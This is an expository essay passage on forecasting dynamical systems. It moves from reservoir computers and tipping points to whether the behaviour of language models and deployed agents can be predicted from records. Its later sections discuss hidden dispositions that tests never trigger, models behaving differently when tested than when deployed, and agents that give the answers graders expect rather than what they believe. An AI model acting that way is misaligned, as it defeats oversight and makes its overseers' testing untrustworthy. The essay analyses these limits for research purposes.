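Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, tested this on a simulated food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator. When the environment's capacity K for the resource exceeds 0.99976, the predator's population fluctuates chaotically for a while and then collapses. The team trained reservoir computers at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, where no collapse occurs. On average, 500 reservoir computers predicted a threshold of 0.9997. Just beyond the threshold,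 they predicted that the predator would survive for about 1,350 time units on average, close to the true 1,330.

This was a modest extrapolation, since the threshold was only 0.01 beyond a training range 0.02 wide. Kong and colleagues report that predictions from individual reservoirs could be far off, and that errors generally grow when the training values are further from the threshold.

Transformers did much worse than reservoirs on the same food chain. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) trained them on the same three values of K, with far more data. The transformers forecast well within the training range, although less accurately than reservoirs. At K = 1.0, just beyond the threshold, they predicted that the oscillations would continue. At higher values of K, one version eventually predicted a collapse in 38% of runs, but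 at an average K of about 1.15. Reservoirs predicted the collapse every time, with a predicted threshold of 0.99986.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that reservoirs have an advantage because a reservoir is itself a dynamical system, so changing p can destroy its attractor much as it destroys the real system's. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (2025) supports this by tracing successful predictions to the trained reservoir's fixed points, the states its own rule leaves unchanged.

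A reservoir may not need to be given the parameter if the data contain enough of its effects. Patel and Ott (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, simulated the Lorenz system while its parameter ρ rose towards 166, where regular cycles give way to chaos. Their reservoirs received a signal that increased steadily with time, but not ρ itself. Trained only on the regular cycles, the reservoirs predicted the change to chaos slightly late and reproduced the chaotic motion well. When ρ rose much less during training, they predicted that the regular cycles would continue. Adding noise to the simulated system fixed this, probably because the noise pushed the state off its usual path, so the training data contained more information about the system's dynamics.

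Patel and Ott's reservoirs also failed on a transition with hysteresis, in which the Lorenz system leaves a resting state and becomes chaotic. The reservoirs succeeded when combined with a physical model that was too inaccurate to make useful predictions alone. Patel and Ott hypothesise that data from before a tipping point are usually enough only if the transition has no hysteresis. The fold in the cubic equation has hysteresis, so under their hypothesis such data would not usually be enough to predict what happens after it.

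### Building in how a parameter acts

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), networks predicted the Lorenz system's change from rest to chaos without retraining on data from the chaotic regime. Their method trains one model on many versions of a system, each with a different value of the control parameter. It gives each version a learned number l, called a feature, and sets the model's weights to

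θ = θ(c) + l θ(v)

All versions share θ(c) and θ(v) and differ only in l. After training, the researchers fit a curve relating l to the control parameter and extend it to a new parameter value.

Trede and colleagues traced the failures of earlier models of this kind to three mismatches with real systems. One is that the feature can alter almost every interaction in the model, whereas a physical parameter usually affects only a few. In the Lorenz equations, ρ appears in only one of the nine possible effects of the three variables on their rates of change, the effect of x on y′, which is ρ − z. In an unconstrained model, the feature can change all nine. The training data do not rule out small false effects of the feature, and these grow in proportion to the distance beyond the training range. Trede and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of θ(v) towards zero and limited how many independent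 patterns it could contain.

A system's resting positions and its motion near them can also depend differently on the same parameter. In the Lorenz system, the resting positions x = ±√(β(ρ − 1)) grow roughly as the square root of ρ, while the entry ρ − z in the Jacobian, the matrix that describes local motion, changes linearly with ρ. A single feature would tie the two together, so the researchers used separate features for the weights that affect local motion and for those that only shift the system's position.

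They could not repair the third mismatch, which affects models that move forward in fixed time steps. For dx/dt = −px with steps of 0.1, the correct rule multiplies x by e^(−0.1p) at each step. A model whose weights depend linearly on p can only multiply it by something like 1 − 0.1p, which leaves out a term of about ½(0.1p)². If the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.01 per step, the safe range ends at about p = 1.4. Trede and colleagues derived a general version of this bound that can be calculated from the trained model. It covers only this source of error, so a model can still fail inside the range. Models that directly learn the rate of change avoid the problem.

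For the Lorenz test, the team trained models at 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, where the system always comes to rest, and tested them at values up to 35. The resting states lose their stability at about 24.7. Models with the constraint on θ(v) reproduced the chaotic regime well beyond the training range, while those without it broke down around the transition. Separate features alone were not enough, but combining them with the constraint gave the smallest errors. Most of the improvement in this example therefore came from assuming that a parameter affects few interactions. On the Selkov system, a model of oscillations in the breakdown of sugar, separate features mattered more and the constraint added no consistent benefit.

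The Lorenz result goes against Patel and Ott's hypothesis, since this transition has hysteresis. But Trede and colleagues had more informative data than Patel and Ott, whose system stayed close to its slowly moving resting state. Trede and colleagues started each run from a random point in a wide region that covers much of the later chaotic attractor. At the higher training values of ρ, such runs can move chaotically for a while before they settle. The data also contained a strong early-warning sign, because small disturbances die out more slowly as ρ rises. The Lorenz equations give a decay rate of about 0.93 at ρ = 5 and 0.07 at ρ = 22.5. The training data therefore contained many signs of the chaotic regime, although no run stayed chaotic.

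The method is only partly data-driven. Trede and colleagues did not tell the model which interaction ρ affects, and they did not use the values of ρ in training. But they needed those values to relate the feature to ρ, and they needed the new value to make a forecast. They also assumed that a parameter acts on only a few interactions, which is a partial account of how the system works, drawn from knowledge of other physical systems. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold everywhere. They tested it on two small simulated systems in which the parameter appears in just one term of the equations.

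## Is a language model the kind of system these theorems describe?

Pendulums, food chains and the atmosphere change smoothly, and an observer often sees only part of their state. A language model running on its own instead moves in discrete steps from one text to the next, and anyone who can read the whole text can see everything the next step depends on. Part of the state is hidden only when someone deploys the model with instructions, tools and users that the observer cannot see, and the deployed system violates most of the assumptions of Takens' theorem.

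### Text generation as a rule of change

Let s(t) be the text in the context window after t steps. The network turns this text into probabilities, the program draws a token w(t+1), and the text changes. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, writes the rule as

s(t+1) = Π(s(t) ∘ w(t+1))

where ∘ means "followed by" and Π removes the oldest tokens once the text is longer than the window. If the window holds three words, "the cat sat" followed by "down" becomes "cat sat down".

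The probabilities for the next text depend only on the present text, regardless of how it was produced. This makes the process a Markov chain. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) built a toy model whose chain is small enough to write out in full. It had two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, so the window could hold only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different texts. A 14-by-14 table giving the probability of every step from one text to another described the model's behaviour completely. In principle, every model with fixed weights has such a table. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the chain's state has to be the whole window, because the latest token alone does not determine the probabilities.

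To save time, the network stores intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of computing them again. These results add no information to the state, because they follow from the text and the weights. Pakniyat proves that using them gives exactly the same scores as a fresh calculation from the text.

For a lone model with fixed weights and no hidden inputs, the visible text is the whole state. An observer can use Takens' theorem to make up for unrecorded variables, but here there are no unrecorded variables. Someone without the weights still cannot predict the next token, because they don't know the rule that produces it from the text.

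### What deployment hides

People who use or study a deployed system often see only the messages between the user and the model. Much of what determines the next message may be missing:

| Hidden part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Operator instructions | A shop tells its support agent never to offer refunds |
| Unseen reasoning | The model writes a thousand tokens of working, and the user sees only the answer |
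| Memory | The program adds notes from last month's conversations to the context |
| Tool results | An agent reads a web page that the conversation log leaves out |
| Users | Nobody knows what the user wants or will type next |
| Model version | The developer installs new weights under the same product name |

The first four are text in the context window, so a complete log would restore them. The developer may have such a log, but a customer or outside researcher often does not. No log contains the user's next message, and a new model version changes the rule itself.

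Engineers have begun to describe such systems with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system from outside. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes each round of a conversation as

c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n), ι(n))

where c is the context, a is the model's output and ι is whatever the user adds. Pakniyat treats a tool result as a jump in the state, because the model stops generating while another program runs and then continues from a context with new text in it.

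This makes the deployed model a driven system. Stark's extension of Takens' theorem applies only if the driver follows a deterministic rule, and nobody has such a rule for what a person types. The version for random inputs applies only if the observer knows the inputs, and an observer can know logged messages but not future ones.

An observer can sometimes infer a hidden instruction from the outputs. If the operator has asked for short answers, every reply is evidence of that instruction. But a ban on refunds may not affect conversations about delivery times. Records with and without the ban would then be identical, and more conversations about delivery times would not reveal it. Mirror-image states of the Lorenz system similarly produce the same record of z.

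### The theorem's assumptions

Takens assumed a smooth rule with a smooth inverse. A language model's rule isn't smooth, because tokens are discrete and there is no text halfway between "yes" and "no". The rule also has no inverse once the context window is full, because each step deletes the oldest token, and two texts that differ only in that token can lead to the same next text.

Token sampling breaks determinism, but less severely than a hidden source of noise would, because each sampled token appears in the text unless it is part of hidden reasoning. Future draws are unknown, so a forecaster can only give probabilities. An operator can remove the draws by always choosing the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), but the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites work that traces such differences to rounding errors and to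 how servers batch requests.

The theorems also require the system's rule to stay the same, but developers replace models, rewrite instructions and add tools. Each of these is an intervention that changes the rule, so records from before it describe the old rule.

The theorem's attractor is harder to find in a language model. A system reaches its attractor only after the effects of its starting state have faded, and a conversation rarely lasts that long. Zekri and colleagues prove that a model that generates text forever by sampling tokens settles into the same long-run distribution of texts whatever the prompt. Their bound on how quickly this happens applies only after the model has generated at least a full context window of tokens. Their toy model took about 300 steps to settle at a temperature of 1 and 30 at a temperature of 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

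A 500-token answer in a 100,000-token window ends long before the prompt leaves the window. We therefore learn little about ordinary use from the attractor dimension of a model that runs endlessly. Forecasters of AI behaviour depend instead on many short records that start from different prompts, and some of those prompts need to resemble the next user's.

### How many contexts are there?

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens has

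100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

possible full contexts. If all of them were equally likely, a given one would return on average once in 10^5,000 steps. Zekri and colleagues make a similar calculation for GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. Its table of probabilities has about 10^9,632 entries that are not zero, and it trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens. GPT-3 could still continue texts it had never seen, so it cannot have worked by looking up whole contexts.

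Any finite set of points has dimension zero, however many points it contains. By the fractal version of the theorem, one reading of almost any observable would therefore be enough to identify the context. This is true but has no practical use, because the observable would have to give each context its own number, and telling 10^5,000 numbers apart takes at least 5,000 digits.

Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid ones as roughly T × b^(K−1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length and b is the number of tokens that could plausibly come next. If b is 10, our example has 10^5 × 10^999 = 10^1,004 valid contexts. This is a tiny fraction of all possible contexts, but still far too many for us to find an exact match.

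Grouping inputs by meaning reduces the number much further. "My parcel hasn't come" and "the package never arrived" share few words, but a support agent will probably handle them the same way. Something similar happens inside networks. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) put 28 questions about four fictional worlds to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The internal representations of a question about Gandalf and another about Mount Doom started far apart but nearly coincided by layer 24. Chytas and Singh call these points of convergence attractors, but they form across the layers of a single calculation and are not states that a system settles into over time.

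The number of contexts a forecaster has to distinguish depends on the forecast. Predicting the exact wording of a reply requires almost every detail of the context, while predicting whether the agent offers a refund may require only a few facts about the order and the shop's policy. Leaving out the other details resembles the coarse-graining that cut the effective dimension of Lorenz's toy atmosphere from about 10 to 3, and it carries the same risk that a small detail can sometimes change the outcome. For example, adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text but can reverse what an agent does. A forecaster who groups contexts by meaning therefore has to know in advance which differences matter.

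### Small changes and chaos

Jaca and colleagues tested whether language models are chaotic. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with greedy decoding so that no token was chosen at random. They slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt at the network's input, rather than the words of the prompt, and compared the altered runs with one another.

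In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs chose the same tokens at first despite the change, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged. This can happen when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. If they score 2.000 and 1.999, a disturbance that lowers the first score by 0.002 reverses the choice, but it would not if the scores were 2 and 1.

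In a chaotic system, the distance would instead grow by a steady factor from the start. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves, which generally matched the data poorly, so they also measured how many tokens the model generated before the first difference. They still conclude that the model shows "hallmark signatures of chaos", including sensitivity to small changes and motion that stays within bounds.

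Greedy decoding has finitely many possible contexts, so a context must eventually recur, and from then on the text repeats forever. Pakniyat proves this and uses it to explain why models get stuck repeating themselves. But the proof allows the loop to be as long as the number of possible contexts, so it cannot explain loops that begin within a page. Having finitely many contexts is also a weak objection to calling greedy decoding chaotic, since a computer simulation of the Lorenz system has finitely many states too, and the Lyapunov exponent still describes it well.

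A better objection is that errors in a language model don't grow steadily. In a chaotic system, a smaller initial error only delays the separation of the two runs, whereas a language model gives the same answer if the error is too small to change any choice of token. Choosing the same token also removes part of the error, because both runs then receive exactly the same new input. The altered prompt can affect later steps only while the network still has access to it.

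Another of the team's experiments, which limited how far back in the text the network could use, supports this account. With a very short span, the texts separated almost at once. With a medium span, they never separated, because the altered prompt moved out of range before any token changed. With a long span, they did separate, but later than with the short one.

The evidence from dimension estimates is also weak. The team applied Grassberger and Procaccia's method to the internal states and found apparent low-dimensional structure in the last layer, but the estimate depended on how they measured distance. They treat the estimate as a sign of structure, not a precise value. They compared the states with random vectors rather than surrogate data, so slow drift in the topic of the text might explain the low estimate.

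The experiment shows sensitivity to tiny changes, but not chaos in the strict sense. Without a stable Lyapunov exponent, a forecaster can't use the formula that calculates forecast time from measurement precision. The texts might separate at the fifth token or the five-hundredth, depending on when the model reaches a near-tie between tokens. The team compared whole texts only for this small model, though they found the same layer-by-layer amplification in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters.

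### Paraphrases that repeat

Simple dynamics do appear when a model works repeatedly on its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence and then to keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds in total. The wording usually began to alternate between two versions rather than drifting further from the original. In one sentence about the US Senate, the description of the filibuster switched between "a safeguard" and "a protection".

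To measure this, the researchers compared each text T(i) with the one from two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

Here d is the share of the text that one would have to edit to turn one version into the other, so τ equals 1 if the texts repeat exactly every second round. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. The better evidence for a cycle is that texts two rounds apart were more alike than texts from successive rounds. A high score does not show a cycle by itself, because any two paraphrases of a sentence share some words.

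The cycle continued when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, and when they alternated among four models. It also appeared in other tasks that a model can reverse, such as translating a text back and forth. Wang and colleagues think reversibility is the cause, because the original sentence is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. Over successive rounds, the models assigned higher probabilities both to the next version and to a return to the previous one.

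The set-up also limited how much the text could vary. Each round started from the previous text alone, the meaning had to stay the same, and the program kept the most probable of ten candidates. Under these conditions a forecaster needs no theory of the model, because the version from two rounds ago predicts the next one well. There is no such reason to expect an agent that receives new tool results at every step to return to an earlier text.

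### Predictive states

Computational mechanics offers a closer counterpart to Takens' theorem for random sequences of symbols. This branch of physics grew out of research on how predictable chaotic systems are. Its starting point, as *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) puts it, is to "group pasts that lead to the same distribution of futures". Each group is a predictive state, which keeps everything in the past that helps to predict the future and discards the rest.

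Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats three steps forever. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Suppose an observer starts watching partway through:

- After seeing 01, the observer knows that these were the two fixed digits, because a random digit is always followed by 0. The next digit is random, and the one after it is certainly 0.
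- After seeing 10, there are two equally likely explanations. Either the 1 was random and a fixed 1 comes next, or the 0 was random and a fixed 0 comes next. The digit after that is 0 with a probability of only one quarter.

In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two pasts still belong to different predictive states because they give different probabilities for later digits. The pasts 01 and 1101 belong to the same state because after either one, the observer is certain that the next digit is random.

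An observer who knows how the source works can keep track of its hidden state with a belief b, which gives a probability to each hidden state. After the observer sees a symbol x, the new belief is

b′(j) = Σ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

The sum runs over all hidden states i. P(x, j | i) is the probability that the source emits x and moves to state j if it is now in state i, and P(x) is the probability the observer assigned to x before seeing it. Like a delay vector, the belief is computed from past observations and used in place of the hidden state. But it usually gives only probabilities for the hidden state, and no fixed number of past symbols, such as Takens' 2d + 1, is always enough.

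Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers compute such beliefs. They trained a small transformer only on the symbols produced by a random source with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about the source's current state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers found a linear formula that turned the network's 64 internal activations into the correct probabilities for the three states, and the points it produced closely matched the fractal. A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the remaining 80%. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

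They also used a source with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about the more distant future, although its training only scored the next symbol. Paul Riechers, one of the researchers, explains in Daniel Filan's interview *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that this happens because a model that predicts the next token as well as possible at every step also predicts the entire future as well as possible.

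*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that Shai and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the network uses these beliefs. Dai, Gao and colleagues made such changes in general-purpose models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). They found that later layers ignored some information in earlier layers, but that other representations affected the predictions. After seeing enough symbols, the 12 models they tested predicted many hidden-state sources almost as well as possible, but no single known algorithm matched the models in every case. A tiny transformer that they trained on one source used a simpler method, predicting from a delay vector by applying fixed weights to roughly the last eight symbols.

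Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) connected sequence models directly to Takens's theorem in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*. They trained one-layer networks to predict the next value of x in the Lorenz system from noisy past values, then tried to recover the unrecorded y and z from the networks' activations. Recovery improved during training, and networks that allowed better recovery generally made better forecasts. State-space models, which continually update a running summary of the past, started with better embeddings than transformers. With enough training, the transformers came close, and they were less sensitive to noise.

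The evidence is weaker for ordinary language, where nobody knows the true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while its activations were pushed in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the push switched to a neighbouring direction at random moments. A smaller model then trained on the text alone. The current direction could be read from its activations for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. The belief about the direction could be only partly recovered, with an R² of 0.49. A model trained on text with a different switching pattern reached 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the eight directions rather than from knowing how they followed one another.

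In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an existing model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, for similar structures. In five of 13 candidates, the combined structure predicted the next token better than its best single part. Altering the activations had a convincing effect on the output for only one of those five, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

Later training can also make a model use information less while it still represents much of that information. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on artificial sources and then trained them further on example answers that ignored part of the hidden state. Afterwards, the information in that part that helps predict the next token was 98% as readable as before, and the information that matters only for later tokens was 75% as readable. But the whole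 part's influence on the model's choices fell to 15% of its original level.

In all these experiments, the network is the forecaster and something else is the hidden system. Someone who wants to forecast the network's own behaviour has to find predictive states for the deployed system, by grouping conversations according to what the model does next. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* states that the necessary information is in the data "provided there is enough of it". For a deployed model, more data may not be enough. Suppose 10% of shops forbid their agents to offer refunds and those agents always obey, while agents at all other shops always offer refunds. If the conversations look the same until a customer asks, they fall into one group with a 10% chance of refusal. That is correct for the average shop in the record, but at any particular shop the true chance is either 0 or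 100%. If more shops adopt the rule, 10% will be wrong for the average shop too.

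## Does observed behaviour determine what an AI system will do in new conditions?

A support agent can have a hidden ban on refunds that does not show up in its record. Some people still expect a long enough record of an AI system's behaviour to reveal everything that matters about it. Joudaki (2025) argues for this view in *In Search of Lost Time*, using Takens' theorem.

### The case for watching longer

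Joudaki imagines two people who both seem nice, one of whom is pleasant only when it benefits them. A skilled pretender can get through a conversation or a short trial, but over years of success, boredom, temptation and loss, the pretence becomes harder to keep up and other people notice inconsistencies. Joudaki expects the same of AI systems. On this view, a long record of a model's behaviour under varied conditions is better evidence than trying to read its motives from its internals.

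By Takens' theorem, past values of one observable can stand in for a system's hidden state, and by analogy, a long series of choices might reveal the disposition behind them. Joudaki also argues that a bad motive that stays hidden forever "is, for practical purposes, inert".

The practical proposal is to treat safety testing like backtesting. Developers would train a model on everything up to some date, test it on the period that follows, and repeat this for many dates. Testers would look for deception, manipulation and attempts to evade oversight.

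Joudaki concedes that Takens assumed a stable system and a record that nobody is manipulating, and that a perfect actor might keep acting. A companion version of *In Search of Lost Time* calls the theorem's assumptions "too clean". Joudaki still argues that a long record is harder to fake than a short test. This seems right, since a long record contains many short tests and can also reveal slow changes.

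### A switch that leaves no trace

The stronger claim, that anything important must eventually show, fails even for a very simple system. Let x be the recorded quantity, and let s be a hidden switch that is always 0 or always 1:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + s · c(t)

Here c is an outside condition. While c is 0, the last term is zero, so a system with s = 0 and one with s = 1 produce the same record from the same starting point, however long they are observed. If c changes to 1, the two systems separate at the next step.

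This doesn't contradict Takens' theorem, because while c is 0, x is an exceptional observable, like z in the Lorenz system. A typical observable would depend on s, but the dependence might be very weak. Suppose the switch raised the rate of some recorded behaviour from 50% to 50.1%. An observer would need about a million observations for that difference to reach two standard errors, and would also have to know the rate with the switch off.

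Joudaki is right that the switch is harmless if c stays at 0 forever, but an observer knows only that c has been 0 so far. Backtesting does not solve this problem, because both systems pass every test if c is 0 in every test period. It also retrains the model at each date, so its results come from different systems rather than one.

The most useful part of the proposal is the requirement to vary conditions. Testers who set c to 1 themselves can find the switch in a single step. But this is an experiment rather than observation, and its success depends on someone thinking of c, not on the length of the record.

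*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version. Any test can produce only a limited set of interactions. If two models behave identically in all of them but differently in other interactions, no way of scoring the test can tell the models apart, and repeating the test doesn't help. The proof assumes that such a pair exists and does not show how likely training is to produce one.

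Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can change between testing and use. The limit depends on I, the amount of information a model's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), which is 10 percentage points for I = 0.005. If the inputs in use are statistically the same as those in testing, I is 0 and the probability of each action is the same. A new tool or a longer task changes the inputs, so it raises I even if the model never works out that an earlier run was a test.

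### One record, many goals and beliefs

Forecasters could try to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour and use them to predict what it would do in new conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to do this by finding a reward function, a score for outcomes that would explain the agent's choices. For example, a robot that always turns left at a junction, where its charger is on the left, may be heading for the charger or may turn left wherever the charger is. If someone moved the charger to the right, the robot would turn right in the first case and left in the second.

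*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour in one environment. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal. But if the agent acts optimally, an observer can remove most of the ambiguity by choosing just a few environments to test it in. Moving the charger is an experiment of this kind.

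In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, for instance by ignoring the reward completely. Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair, because absurd pairs like this are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Watching the agent in many environments does not necessarily help either.

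Their argument matters most to someone who wants to help the agent. An agent that maximises R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, so a helper could end up pursuing the opposite of what the agent wants. A forecaster doesn't need to choose between these two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every environment. The forecaster's problem is with explanations that fit the same record but predict different behaviour in new conditions, like the two for the robot.

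An agent's beliefs can be just as hard to infer from its behaviour. In Friedl, Ward and colleagues' *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather, but cannot directly observe whether the sun was shining. Training could produce an agent that reports what it believes, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. As long as the developers' marks are right, both agents give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ later, on questions where the developers would be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct, though training might still usually produce it.

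### Two models of the same patients

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind worked out how much a record of a competent agent's behaviour determines what it will do in new conditions. They represent the agent's world model as a set of rules, one for each variable. Each rule calculates its variable from other variables and unrecorded influences. A belief is any probability calculated from the model. They claim only that the AI's behaviour fits such rules, not that the AI contains them.

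An AI is called grounded in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for the outcomes of each decision made there. A grounded AI can still be wrong about other environments, or about why things happen.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Blood pressure, Z, is at level 0 or 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise.

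| Patient type | Z | Y with treatment 0 | Y with treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI that maximises the average outcome chooses treatment 1. Now suppose that all the patients also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1, and that the AI knows this. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table above but disagree about what happens next:

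| Patient type, with Z fixed at 1 | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it keeps choosing treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. The two models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because the record contains no outcomes for them at that level. More records of patients without the second drug would not reveal which model the AI has.

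### When can an observer rule out a decision?

The record still narrows the possibilities. Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so with the second drug a grounded AI must expect it to work for between 40% and 100% of patients. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so the AI must expect it to work for between 20% and 80%. The preference gap, the AI's expected outcome from treatment 1 minus that from treatment 0, must therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any record, it could be between −1 and 1.

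Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever compatible world model the AI has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. The medical AI is neither, because its preference gap could be positive or negative.

Their main theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Suppose an intervention sets Z to the value z, and the AI also sees some context c, such as the patient's age. For each decision d, let

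- a(d) be the probability, in the original environment, that the context is c and Z happens to equal z
- y(d) be the average outcome in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1
- u(d) be the probability that Z has some other value.

An observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

a(d) y(d) / [a(d) + u(d)] > [a(d*) y(d*) + u(d*)] / [a(d*) + u(d*)]

The left side is the worst result the AI could expect from d, given the record. It assumes that every case where Z used to have another value now falls into context c and turns out badly. The right side is the best result the AI could expect from d*, assuming all those cases turn out well. If the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*, a grounded AI that maximises expected outcomes will not choose d*. The observer can calculate every term from a complete enough record.

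If the AI sees no context, a(d) + u(d) equals 1 and the condition becomes

a(d) y(d) > a(d*) y(d*) + u(d*)

For the medical AI, ruling out treatment 0 would require 0.4 to be greater than 0.2 + 0.6. Ruling out treatment 1 would require 0.2 to be greater than 0.4 + 0.6.

With different numbers, the observer can make a definite prediction. Suppose 90% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1, and among them treatment 1 works for 80% and treatment 0 for 30%. Then treatment 1 works for at least 72% of all patients after the intervention, and treatment 0 for at most 27% + 10% = 37%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. If only 60% of patients start at level 1, these bounds are 48% and 58%, and the observer can't rule out either treatment. With these success rates, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of patients start at level 1.

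Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the simplified condition can never hold if z occurred in half the cases or fewer under both decisions. The theorem is therefore most useful for interventions that make z universal when it is already common, and it gives no prediction when z has never occurred.

### Weaker assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example under several other assumptions. In the table below, each number is the smallest possible advantage of one treatment over the other. A positive number would let an observer rule out the other treatment.

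| What the observer assumes | Advantage of treatment 1 over 0 is at least | Advantage of treatment 0 over 1 is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded AI, Z fixed at 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's probabilities slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Z = 1 becomes more common, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any event. The researchers estimated these limits by trying random distributions, which can miss the worst case. Applying their definition directly gives −0.6 and −0.9.

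In the third row, the AI has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. If the observer knows nothing about how this measure and the recorded outcome are related, both limits fall to −1.

In the last two rows, the change is only partly understood. In one, the AI moves to a population where 90% of patients have Z = 1 instead of 40%, but nobody knows why. In the other, the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that in the second case no record of past behaviour, however detailed, can rule out any decision. This second case is common in deployment, where a developer may know that users will be different but not how.

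An AI may also choose options that are slightly worse than the best one. If it tolerates a loss of up to λ, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than λ. In the example where 90% of patients start at level 1, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.35, so the prediction still holds if λ is 0.3.

The same approach gives limits on what an AI believes about harm and fairness. Suppose treatment 0 is the default. The harm from treatment 1 is then the share of patients who would do well with treatment 0 but not with treatment 1. The record gives success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, so this share must be between

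max(0, 0.4 − 0.6) = 0 and min(0.4, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4

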